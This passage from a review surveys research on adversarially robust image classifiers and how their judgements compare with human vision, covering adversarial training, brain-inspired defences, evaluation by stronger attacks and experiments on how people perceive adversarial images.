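| Cue-conflict | 17.4% | 43.1% | 77.6% |
| Silhouettes | 48.1% | 58.8% | 75.3% |
| Repainted in artistic styles | 34.4% | 43.3% | 47.1% |
| Rotated | 73.9% | 64.1% | 84.5% |
| Fine detail only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 46.4% |
| Added noise | 38.0% | 26.3% | 55.4% |
| Reduced contrast | 83.6% | 29.3% | 66.1% |

In the first three rows, adversarial training moves the network's accuracy towards people's. In the last four it lowers accuracy, with a large drop for low contrast. The ordinary network was better than people at recognising low-contrast pictures, and the robust one is much worse. A small transformer, XCiT-S, showed the same pattern, with low-contrast accuracy falling from 98.9% to 47.6%.

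The robust ResNet-50 also made more human-like mistakes, with an error consistency of 0.247, compared with 0.179 for the ordinary version. Some of that increase may come from its higher accuracy on silhouettes and cue-conflict images, where Geirhos's team found that accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly.

Gavrikov and colleagues explain the pattern through spatial frequency, which measures how finely brightness varies across a picture. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine texture. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to faint high-frequency patterns, because attacks can exploit them. The network then has to rely more on low frequencies, which carry overall shape. However, attacked training images contain nearly the same mix of frequencies as ordinary photographs, so the training doesn't prepare a network for pictures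 with a very different mix, such as noisy or low-contrast ones. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't explain everything. For example, adversarial training improved convolutional networks' accuracy on repainted pictures but reduced the transformer's.

### A wider band of frequencies

People recognise objects using a narrow range of spatial frequencies. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured this range in 14 people and 76 networks. They converted photographs to greyscale, reduced the contrast to 20% and added noise in one narrow band of frequencies at a time. For each band, they estimated how much noise reduced accuracy to 50% on a 16-category task. If a little noise is enough, the person or network depends heavily on that band.

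For people, the important range was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. Earlier experiments had found about the same width for letters and simple striped patterns. The networks' ranges were 2.3 to 5.98 octaves wide, so their highest frequencies were about 5 to 63 times their lowest. Networks are therefore vulnerable to both coarse and fine noise that barely affects people.

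Subramanian and colleagues had ten versions of a ResNet-50 that differed only in their ℓ2 adversarial training budget, from 0 to 5. As robustness rose, the range generally became wider and so less like the human one. The increase can't have been completely steady, because the network trained at a budget of 1 had the widest range of all.

The authors suggest that narrowing the range might make networks more robust, but their results give little support for this. Among the adversarially trained networks, wider ranges went with greater robustness. Their main evidence is that people have a narrow range and are robust, but people differ from these networks in many other ways.

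The low contrast of the test pictures may also have exaggerated the widening. Gavrikov and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks are unusually bad at recognising low-contrast images. If a network is only slightly above 50% accuracy before any noise is added, a little noise in almost any band will push it below that level, and its range will look wide. Repeating the experiment at an intermediate contrast could test this. Full contrast would be difficult to use because strong noise would push many pixels beyond black or white.

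In the V1 study, the frequencies that individual units of robust networks respond to most were closer to those of V1 neurons. This need not contradict the wider range, which concerns the noise that disrupts the whole network's answers.

### Controversial stimuli

Most of these tests start from a photograph or a standard set of altered pictures, on which different models may give similar answers. Controversial stimuli are images designed to make models disagree, so that people's answers can show which model judges images more as they do. According to Reznik and colleagues, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced this approach in 2020 with MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. People tended to agree with an adversarially trained model when it disagreed with an ordinary one, but they often couldn't recognise anything in images on which two robust models disagreed.

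An unrecognisable image is a poor test of where a model draws the line between two categories, because classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs and not to tell cats from meaningless patterns. Reznik and colleagues therefore used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs. Instead of adjusting pixels, they adjusted 130 numbers that control what BigGAN draws. For two classifiers, f and g, and two different categories, A and B, they looked for the image x that minimises

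−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

where f(A | x) is the probability that f gives to category A. If each classifier gives its own target a probability of 0.9, the total is 0.21. If one gives 0.99 and the other only 0.10, it is 2.31. A low total therefore requires both models to be confident in different answers. The search tries a group of candidates, favours the better ones and repeats. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't affect it.

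The team used four classifiers that are robust to ℓ∞ changes of 4/255: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. For each of the six possible pairs of classifiers, they made three images for every ordered combination of two categories from a list of eight, which included lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship. With 56 combinations, this gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 images, choosing between the two categories and saying whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each image.

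The first analysis tested each classifier only on the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The last column shows how often a person's choice matched the majority choice of the other nine people.

| | Match with individual people | Match from other people's majority |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% | |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% | |
| Swin-L | 49.3% | |
| ViT-B | 48.6% | |
| Range | 48.6–51.3% | 85.0–86.8% |

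None of the models matched people's judgements significantly more or less often than guessing would. Unclear pictures can't explain this, because even on images about which all ten people agreed, the models matched them between 45.3% and 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the models matched between 48.0% and 52.6% of their answers, while the majority answer of the other people matched about 93%. A finer analysis that took account of confidence found a weak positive relation for the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, but not for the two transformers.

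The average had to be 50%, because the two target models disagree on every image and each person's choice therefore matches exactly one of them. Even if all four models agreed with people on nearly every ordinary photograph, they would still average 50% on images chosen because two of them disagree. An individual model could have scored much higher, however. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one model's preferences, with realistic variation between individuals, that model matched between 85.5% and 87.9% of the simulated choices. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four models is much closer to people than the others, but it can't show how far they all are from people.

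The other two tests give better evidence of that distance. On images made with the other three models, each classifier matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. The 17 other models from RobustBench, which were not used to make the images, matched individual people 67.3% of the time on average. Two people who judged the same image agreed 81.3% of the time, 14 percentage points more. The robust models agreed with one another on 67.2% of images, about as often as they matched people.

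Among the 17 models, neither clean nor robust accuracy significantly predicted agreement with human judgements. That fits the metamer results, in which adversarial training helped but the most robust models did not clearly do best.

### Robustness near photographs and far from them

Reznik and colleagues say their findings are compatible with the more positive studies because adversarial training constrains a model only near its training photographs. Two models can therefore be equally robust near photographs of lions and race cars but disagree about a strange picture that falls between those photographs, even when people classify it consistently.

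Gaziv's experiment complicates this explanation, because people's answers still tended to move in the intended direction when pictures differed from photographs by up to ten times the network's training budget. The effect of adversarial training therefore extends beyond that budget. The two teams' results may differ because they chose their images differently. Gaziv and colleagues needed a picture that moved one robust network towards a category. Reznik and colleagues needed one that two robust networks confidently placed in different categories, which ensures that at least one network disagrees with any given person. Reznik's method therefore finds images on which robust networks and people disagree, even if they agree on many others.

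Reznik and colleagues suggest a possible remedy: classifiers that learn what images in each category look like, not only how to separate the categories. In Golan's experiments with digits and small pictures, these generative classifiers predicted people's choices better than standard ones did. Nobody has yet tested whether their boundaries are also more human-like on controversial stimuli at the scale of ImageNet.

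The 1,008 images cover only eight categories, and people had to choose between two labels even if they would have called the object something else. All the models were robust to the same kind of attack, ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, so models trained for other kinds of robustness might behave differently. The images also come from a search for disagreements between robust models, so 67.3% is not an estimate of how often such models agree with people about ordinary photographs.

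The study also included no ordinarily trained models, so it shows that robust models still differ from people but not whether adversarial training made that difference smaller or larger. Testing ordinary versions of the same architectures on the published images would help, although the comparison would somewhat favour the ordinary models, because the images were found by searching for weaknesses in robust ones. A fairer set would also include images on which ordinary models disagree with each other and with robust models.

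## Does training a model to be more human-like make it robust?

Adversarial training usually makes a network's judgements more like people's, but this doesn't show that making a network more human-like would make it robust. To test that, researchers have trained networks on brain recordings or human judgements, or built a model of part of the visual system into them, and then attacked the networks. Most of these studies report some gain in robustness. In the two designs that other teams later tested with stronger attacks, within the usual limits on perturbation size, most of the apparent robustness disappeared.

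### Training on brain recordings

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed natural images to mice and recorded the responses of thousands of neurons in the visual cortex. Because these responses are noisy, the team fitted models that predict them and used the predictions instead of the raw recordings. For millions of pairs of images, they calculated how similar the predicted responses were. They then trained image classifiers with an extra penalty:

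total loss = classification loss + λ × mismatch between the network's similarities and the mouse's

The weight λ sets how much the mouse data influence training. If two pictures have a similarity of 0.8 in the mouse's cortex but only 0.3 in one of the network's intermediate layers, the penalty pushes that layer to represent them more similarly, whatever their labels.

The networks trained with the penalty were more robust to random noise and adversarial attacks on greyscale CIFAR images. In a later paper, Dapello's team points out that mice see much less sharply than macaques or people, and that the method can't show which properties of the mouse cortex helped. The penalty might, for example, only teach a network to ignore fine detail.

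Later studies used recordings from macaques. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, trained one network to classify images and predict the responses of V1 neurons. They tested it on 14 kinds of image corruption, so their results are better evidence of robustness to distorted images than to attacks. In 2022, Dapello and others instead trained a network to make its representations more like those in IT, the last of the four macaque areas. According to the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), this kind of training produces high adversarial robustness and human-like patterns of error, even for unseen categories of object. Gains like these start from networks with almost no robustness to perturbations of the usual sizes, so a large relative improvement can still leave a network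 easy to fool.

The reported gains in robustness from human recordings are smaller but consistent. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness* (2024) trained object-recognition networks jointly on images and human EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in the conference abstract *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases*, asked why such training helps. They studied networks aligned with recordings from successive areas of the human visual pathway. Networks aligned with higher areas had earlier shown larger gains in robustness. These networks relied less on fine detail and more on low spatial frequencies and the "human channel", the narrow band that Subramanian's team had found people use to recognise objects.

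This suggested that the change in frequencies might cause the robustness. To test this, Shao and colleagues trained other networks to prefer low frequencies or the human channel without using brain data. They filtered the training images or added noise to the unwanted bands. Neither preference improved robustness in any condition, and neither made the networks' representations more human-like.

The result counts against Subramanian's suggestion that a narrower frequency range might make networks more robust. It also makes it less likely that neural training works only by teaching networks to ignore fine detail, at least with human recordings. We don't yet know what else the networks learn from the recordings.

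### A model of V1 at the front of the network

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) first surveyed 30 convolutional networks. A network's ability to predict the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons had a correlation of 0.85 with its accuracy under very small attacks, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks. This is far stronger than the link between neural scores and robustness in Hoak's survey, which averaged benchmarks from several brain areas and covered a wider range of models.

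To test whether the link was causal, the team built VOneNets, in which a fixed model of V1 replaces the first layers of an ordinary network. The image passes through three steps:

1. A bank of filters responds to stripes of particular orientations and widths. The team drew these settings from published measurements of primate neurons, and training never changes them.
2. Half of the channels imitate V1's simple cells, which respond to stripes in an exact position. The other half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts.
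3. Each channel adds random noise with a variance equal to its response, because the firing of real neurons varies in about this way. The noise stays on during both training and testing.

The rest of the network then learns to classify images from this noisy output. Dapello and colleagues attacked the networks using PGD under three norms, with two budgets for each. The ℓ∞ budgets were about 0.25/255 and 1/255, compared with the usual 4/255 on ImageNet. Because the noise disturbs the gradient, they averaged ten gradients at each step of the attack. The table shows mean accuracy over the six attacks.

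| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 16.4% | 22% |
| With the V1 front end | 71.7% | 51.1% | 71% |
| Adversarially trained at 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 84% |

Against small attacks, the V1 front end appears to give nearly all the robustness of adversarial training with less than a third of the loss in clean accuracy. But this comparison favours the V1 front end, because attacks this small barely test a network trained to withstand 4/255. The adversarially trained network scores low mainly because its clean accuracy is low. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the accuracy of the network with the V1 front end fell nearly to chance.

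The noise accounts for most of the gain. Without it, accuracy under attack dropped by 30.6 points to about 20%, four points above the ordinary network. The noise-free version still predicted the responses of V1 neurons about as well as the full version. Two networks can therefore match V1 about equally well on this measure but differ greatly in robustness.

Noise explains only part of the improvement. Adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half as much improvement on a score combining attacks and distorted images. When the team trained the network with noise but turned it off during the attack and the test, the network kept more than half of its gain. Training with noise had apparently taught the later layers more robust features, so at these small attack budgets the gain doesn't come only from noise interfering with the attack.

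### VOneNets at the usual budget

Hoak and colleagues dropped all seven VOneNets from their survey because AutoAttack would not run on them, and suggested that earlier studies might have overestimated the models' robustness. AutoAttack's failure to run is only indirect evidence of this. Su and Kempe tested it directly on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023).

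They gave a small three-layer network different first stages and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD, again averaging ten gradients at each step. They also ran the version of AutoAttack meant for models with random components.

| First stage | Noise | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 filters | Like that of neurons | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 filters | None | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
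| Random filters | Like that of neurons | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Wavelets | Uniform, mild | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Learned filters, adversarial training | None | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

Under AutoAttack, the V1 network is slightly more robust than the adversarially trained one, but under PGD it has less than a third of that network's robust accuracy. The lower figure in each row is the better estimate because it comes from the more effective attack. In this table, AutoAttack is the weaker attack on every network with noise. In a more extreme example, *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) estimates that some randomised ensembles score near the top under AutoAttack but have virtually zero accuracy under adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence.

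The V1 network's 9.5% accuracy is about chance level for ten categories. Su and Kempe still consider the gain real, because the ordinary network's accuracy falls to zero.

The wavelet result makes it harder to attribute the robustness to similarity with the brain. Wavelets are mathematical filters that break an image into patterns of different sizes, and their design uses no monkey data. With mild noise, they gave more than twice the robust accuracy of the V1 filters and almost the same clean accuracy. The robustness seems to come from combining fixed, well-structured filters with noise, and a close match to the macaque brain isn't necessary.

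These results largely settle the dispute for the usual attack sizes. Su and Kempe used a tiny network on tiny pictures, so they didn't retest the 51.1% for ImageNet. That figure may well be right for very small attacks, but the original team's own attack at 4/255 also left little robustness. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) builds on VOneNet by adding earlier stages of the visual system and leaving out the noise, and it aims at robustness to common image distortions.

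### Labels that record human uncertainty

Training on human judgements is a more direct approach. In 2019, Peterson and others collected many people's answers for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and trained classifiers on the distribution of answers for each image. They reported that these soft labels gave the classifiers some robustness to adversarial attacks.

Suppose 70% of people call a blurry picture a cat and 30% call it a dog. The usual loss for a soft label is

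loss = −0.7 ln p(cat) − 0.3 ln p(dog)

The loss is lowest when the network gives a probability of 0.7 to "cat" and 0.3 to "dog". Training on an ordinary label would instead push the probability of "cat" towards 1, even though people are unsure.

There is a reason to doubt that this alone could make a network very robust. The loss constrains the network's answer on the unaltered picture but not on slightly changed versions. To a first approximation, the distance an attacker has to move an image is

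distance to the boundary ≈ gap between the two scores / steepness of the gap

The gap between the scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, at probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and 4.6 at probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Soft labels therefore make this picture harder to attack only if they also make the network's scores around it less than a fifth as steep. When nearly everyone agrees on a picture, its soft label is almost the same as its ordinary one.

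### Training a network to use the features people use

The neural harmonizer, the training method that Linsley and colleagues used for the harmonized networks in their 283-model survey, teaches a network which parts of a picture matter to people. Its loss adds a comparison with the human ClickMe maps to ordinary training:

1. Compute the network's gradient map for the picture.
2. Blur and shrink both this map and the human map to several sizes, so that the comparison covers both broad regions and finer detail.
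3. Rescale each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then set all negative values to zero.
4. Add up the differences between the network's map and the human map at every size.
5. Multiply the total by a chosen weight and add it to the classification loss and a small penalty on large parameters.

For training images without a human map, the network learned only from the label.

A harmonized ResNet-50 had 61% of the perturbation tolerance of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (14.69 compared with 23.95), but it was 14% more accurate on ImageNet. Its accuracy of 77.2% matched that of an ordinary network. Successful attacks on harmonized networks also fell more on the parts of the image that people use. In one example, the attack distorted a monkey's face and left the rest of the image almost untouched.

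It is unclear how much of the 14.69 comes from the human maps. The team trained control networks without the maps for four architectures, but not for ResNet-50. The recipe also included mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and label smoothing, which makes the network's predictions less confident. In comparisons by Hesse's team, a modernised training recipe without human data nearly quadrupled robustness under weak attacks but barely changed it under AutoAttack.

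The loss gives another reason for caution, because it directly controls where a network is sensitive but not how sensitive it is. Doubling every value in the network's gradient would roughly halve the change needed to fool it, but the penalty would stay the same because the rescaling in step 3 removes the difference. The harmonizer can therefore increase tolerance only indirectly. For example, matching the blurred human maps might also make the network respond more smoothly.

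The survey's three-step attack also follows the gradients that the harmonizer reshaped. A longer attack might find smaller changes that the first few gradients don't point to. AutoAttack and an adaptive attack would show whether the gain is real, but the team didn't report either.

Four of the harmonized networks could provide a better test of whether human-like features cause robustness. They share one architecture, MaxViT Tiny, and differ in the weight given during training to matching the human maps. As that weight rose from 1 to 10, their agreement with the maps rose from 45% to 59% and their accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.1%. If human-like features cause robustness, tolerance to a strong attack should rise steadily with that weight.

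### An ensemble modelled on eye movements

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) took inspiration from the small movements that eyes constantly make, which give the brain many slightly different views of an object. Their network receives four copies of each CIFAR picture, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. Each copy has random noise, a small shift, and slight changes in contrast and colour. The network classifies all four together.

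When an attack makes a network's final layer classify a dog as a car, most of the earlier layers still represent a dog. For the second part of their design, Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore trained a simple classifier on each layer and combined the classifiers' answers using a method called CrossMax.

Suppose one of five layers is fooled and gives "car" a score of 50, while the other four give it 0, and all five give "dog" a score of 4. The averages are 10 for "car" and 4 for "dog", so the fooled layer determines the answer. CrossMax first adjusts the scores so that no single layer or category can dominate, then uses the third-highest score for each category. Even without the adjustment, this gives 0 for "car" and 4 for "dog", so "dog" wins.

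Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three of these networks and, without adversarial training, reported robust accuracies of 71.9% on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100, both at 8/255. The best adversarially trained models at the time had 73.7% and 42.7%. Attacks on their model also tended to change images in ways that people could interpret. They proposed that if attacks on a model typically look meaningful to people, the model will also be robust.

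In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the publicly released version of the defense and tested it with increasingly effective attacks. They used 100 test images and averaged each result over ten runs.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
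| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The defence had masked its gradients in two ways. First, its random changes made the loss so jagged that the gradient from one pass poorly predicted the gradient from the next. Averaging many gradients smoothed this out. Second, CrossMax hid useful gradients, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a plain average, attacked that version and used the same altered images against the original.

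An earlier version of their report gave a robust accuracy near zero because of a bug. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the bug to how the attack applied its limit of 8/255 on changes to the image. The attack ran in rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug, and the table above gives their corrected results.

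Fort reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under correctly limited adaptive attacks for a stronger version of the ensemble that used all 54 layers of the network. This is better than 13.6% but still appears far below the original 48%. He also argues that some successful attacks changed what people saw in the picture.

Zhang and colleagues found that some of their attacks produced interpretable changes and others didn't. They concluded that a network's gradients can look meaningful to people even when the network isn't very robust. This matters for the harmonizer too, because it trains gradients to match human maps and nobody has reported a comparable attack on it.

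### Comparison with adversarial training

Dividing each model's robust accuracy by that of an adversarially trained model puts the CIFAR results on a common scale. Ordinary networks have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, so this ratio is roughly the share of adversarial training's gain that the human-inspired design achieves.

| Design | Compared with | Under AutoAttack | Under the strongest attack tried |
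|---|---|---|---|
| V1 front end, CIFAR-10 | The same small network, adversarially trained | 105% | 36% |
| Multi-resolution ensemble, CIFAR-10 | Best model in 2024 | 84% | 15% |
| Multi-resolution ensemble, CIFAR-100 | Best model in 2024 | 112% | 32% |

The models in the last two rows are a demanding comparison because the best ones used large amounts of generated data or other improvements. The ensemble has about 25% robust accuracy, compared with 44.0% for the early CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's team, but it loses less clean accuracy and needs no adversarial training.

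For the V1 front end on ImageNet, the same calculation gives 97%, starting from the ordinary network's 16.4%, but only at very small perturbation budgets. The harmonizer can't be placed on this scale because its 61% is a share of total tolerance, and the team didn't report the tolerance of a matching ordinary ResNet-50.

These designs might still be useful in combination with adversarial training, as Dapello and colleagues suggested for VOneNets. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried such a combination and reported robust accuracy of 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and 51.3% on CIFAR-100, above the records of the time. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test those models because neither the models nor their training code was public. AutoAttack had greatly overestimated the robustness of the version without adversarial training, so the combined models need to be tested with an adaptive attack before anyone can say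 how much the human-inspired part adds.

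## Do attacked images still look the same to people?

Robust accuracy is a fair measure only if people would still give each attacked image its original label. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) calls an attack consistent if it leaves the true class unchanged and inconsistent otherwise, and notes that most practical work on robust vision assumes that attacks are consistent. This assumption is fairly safe for ordinarily trained models, because very faint changes are enough to make them misclassify an image, but it is less safe for the most robust models, which fail only under changes that sometimes alter what people see.

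### The images that fool a robust model

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the assumption on their own record-setting CIFAR-10 model. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members classified the attacked versions of these images, rated their confidence in each answer as low or high, and later classified the unattacked versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose model that can read images, also classified the attacked versions.

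The team called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, such as seeing a dog in a picture labelled "horse". The other invalid images showed no clear object.

On average, people classified about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. If people also classified the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the plateau that the team's scaling laws predict for models. Removing the 727 invalid images raises the model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

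The attack caused only some of the human errors. The model's clean accuracy is 93.68%, so it misclassifies about 632 test images even without an attack, which is nearly a quarter of the 2,629. People also made mistakes on some of the unattacked versions. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions, so the attack added about 660 errors if the 25% is a drop in percentage points, or about 560 if it is a relative drop. The average person made about 950 errors. The attack therefore accounts for roughly 6 of the 9.5 percentage points by which human accuracy falls short of 100%, and the close match with the scaling laws may be partly a coincidence.

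The 90.46% also doesn't measure human robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the attack searched for changes that fool their model, not people. An attack designed to fool people might fool them more often. People also never saw the 7,371 attacked images that the model classified correctly, and some of those may no longer look like their labels either. The sample was only three researchers who knew the dataset, and the team has put some of the images online as a quiz to collect more answers.

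Fort reports similar cases from attacks on his multi-resolution ensemble. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images, both within 8/255, the standard limit on perturbation size, and a short list of possible categories. Most people agreed with the model's wrong answers, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. This shows that attacks within the standard limit can change what people see, but two chosen images can't show how often that happens.

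### Models that ignore changes people can see

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its answer when the object in the image has changed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls images that cause this failure invariance adversarial examples. Robust accuracy doesn't count these failures, and can even be higher for models that make them.

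The conflict follows from the definition of robustness. Let h(x) be the label people give to image x and f(x) the model's label. Suppose some change δ within the budget makes people see a different class:

h(x + δ) ≠ h(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Suppose a change δ within the attack budget alters the label people give an image, so that h(x + δ) ≠ h(x), where h is people's label and f is the model's. Then no model can be robust at x and also agree with people about every image within the budget. A robust model that labels x correctly keeps that label for the changed image, f(x + δ) = f(x) = h(x), and so disagrees with people about it. A model that agrees with people about both images has to change its label, and the benchmark counts it as fooled.

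Tramèr and colleagues made such images from MNIST digits. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and then altered the original to resemble it more closely within the budget. One author also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled both altered and unaltered digits.

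At least 70% of people agreed on a new label for 21% of the automatically altered digits when the ℓ∞ budget was 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The share of digits relabeled this way was 37% at a budget of 0.4, and 88% for the digits altered by hand.

Models with defences did worse than an undefended network on the digits that people labelled differently after the attack. At a budget of 0.3, the undefended network agreed with people's new labels 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained for that budget never did. Networks trained to withstand larger changes agreed with people less, and even those trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed less than the undefended network.

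One of the models was mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the model would keep its original answer even when the alteration had changed the right one.

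Such a model can still score well on the test set because MNIST digits are centred and upright, so crude features can predict the label. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels as an example. It helps to identify an 8 and is hard to change with a small attack, but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Randomly rotating and shifting the training images made the models agree with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still agreed less often than the undefended model.

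These results are also an example of the gap in Yang's team's argument from separated classes. MNIST passes their test at a budget of 0.3, yet people easily recognise digits that lie between those in the dataset.

A budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so the MNIST figures don't carry over directly to photographs. The 2020 paper's photographic examples also exceed the usual budgets. One replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple using an ℓ2 change of 19, while the common budget is 3. Random noise of the same size is barely visible, so the norm is a poor measure of how much change people see. A distance measure that fully matched human judgement would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, since one could then label any image by its nearest example.

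They expected the conflict to appear in photographs once models became robust enough. The invalid CIFAR-10 images from 2024 fit that prediction, but that study looked only at images where the model changed its answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that leave a model's answer the same. It says that whether robustness to small changes also protects against these large ones is an open question. On MNIST, robustness to small changes made a closely related problem worse.

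### Small changes also influence people, but weakly

An attack may push people's judgement in the same direction as the model's, even when they keep the original label. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this by showing 38 people images for about a fifteenth of a second and asking them to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

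The researchers designed each change to fool ten ordinarily trained networks at once, with the networks' input blurred roughly as the eye would blur it. They allowed changes of up to 32/255, which people could see. As a control, they turned the pattern upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped pattern distorted the photograph by the same amount but hardly affected networks.

People made more mistakes with the real attack than with the control. In another test, both available answers were wrong. For example, participants might have to choose between cat and dog for a picture of an aeroplane that had been altered to make the networks classify it as a dog. They chose the attack's target more often than chance. But Elsayed and colleagues judged that people with unlimited time would generally still see the original class.

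In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used pixel changes of only 2/255 to 16/255 and let people take as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph and chose, for example, the more cat-like one, though neither needed to look like a cat. In one experiment, the same pair appeared with two different questions. People's choices shifted with the question, so they were not simply picking the less distorted copy.

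The table includes effect sizes from both sets of experiments as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Task | Largest change | Result | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an image seen briefly | 32/255 | 4 to 9 points more errors than with the flipped pattern | 0.66 |
| Cat or dog, no time limit | 32/255 | 13.5% errors, compared with 8.9% for the flipped pattern | 0.45 |
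| Choose the copy more like a named class, no time limit | 2/255 | 52% chose the copy the attack favoured, with 50% expected by chance | 0.18 |

In the last task, a network that the researchers had not used to design the changes chose the favoured copy 85.3% of the time. Averaged over all four sizes of change, people's bias was 3 to 7 percentage points above chance, depending on the experiment. By a standard measure, partial eta squared, the bias accounted for 25% to 29% of the variance, mainly because this small bias was so consistent across the almost 400 people in each experiment.

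People made relatively few mistakes when classifying a single altered image, even at 16/255, so these attacks influence people without usually changing the label they choose. The networks used to create the attacks were not the highly robust kind that Bartoldson's team attacked. This may help explain the weak effect, since Gaziv's team found a contrast between robust and ordinary networks.

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared attacks from a convolutional network and a transformer with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy. When people were asked which of two images looked more like the target class, they chose the transformer's between 60% and 63% of the time (d = 0.91). The transformer relied slightly more on shape, and the changes its attacks made to images tended to follow the edges of objects. This suggests that attacks on more human-like models influence people more, though a comparison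 of two models isn't enough to establish the cause.

### Can people guess the model's mistake?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a network had given to an image. Many of the images were abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as a bagel or a pinwheel, rather than slightly altered photographs. When the alternative was a random label, people chose the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human and machine judgements of such images are reliably related.

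Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that counting participants who beat chance exaggerates the agreement. In a version with 48 labels to choose from, someone who matched the network on only two of 48 images counted as agreeing with it. By this method, even 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted. The reply instead reports the average share of matching answers:

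| Images and number of labels | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, 2 labels | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Altered digits, 9 labels | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, 2 labels | 73.5% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues also ran new experiments with ten of the abstract patterns and four labels each. When the other three labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time (d = 1.54). When all four labels shared an obvious feature with the pattern, such as an orange curve that could suggest a volcano or a table lamp, they chose it 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance (d = 0.30). People seem to have ruled out implausible labels instead of recognising the network's label in the pattern.

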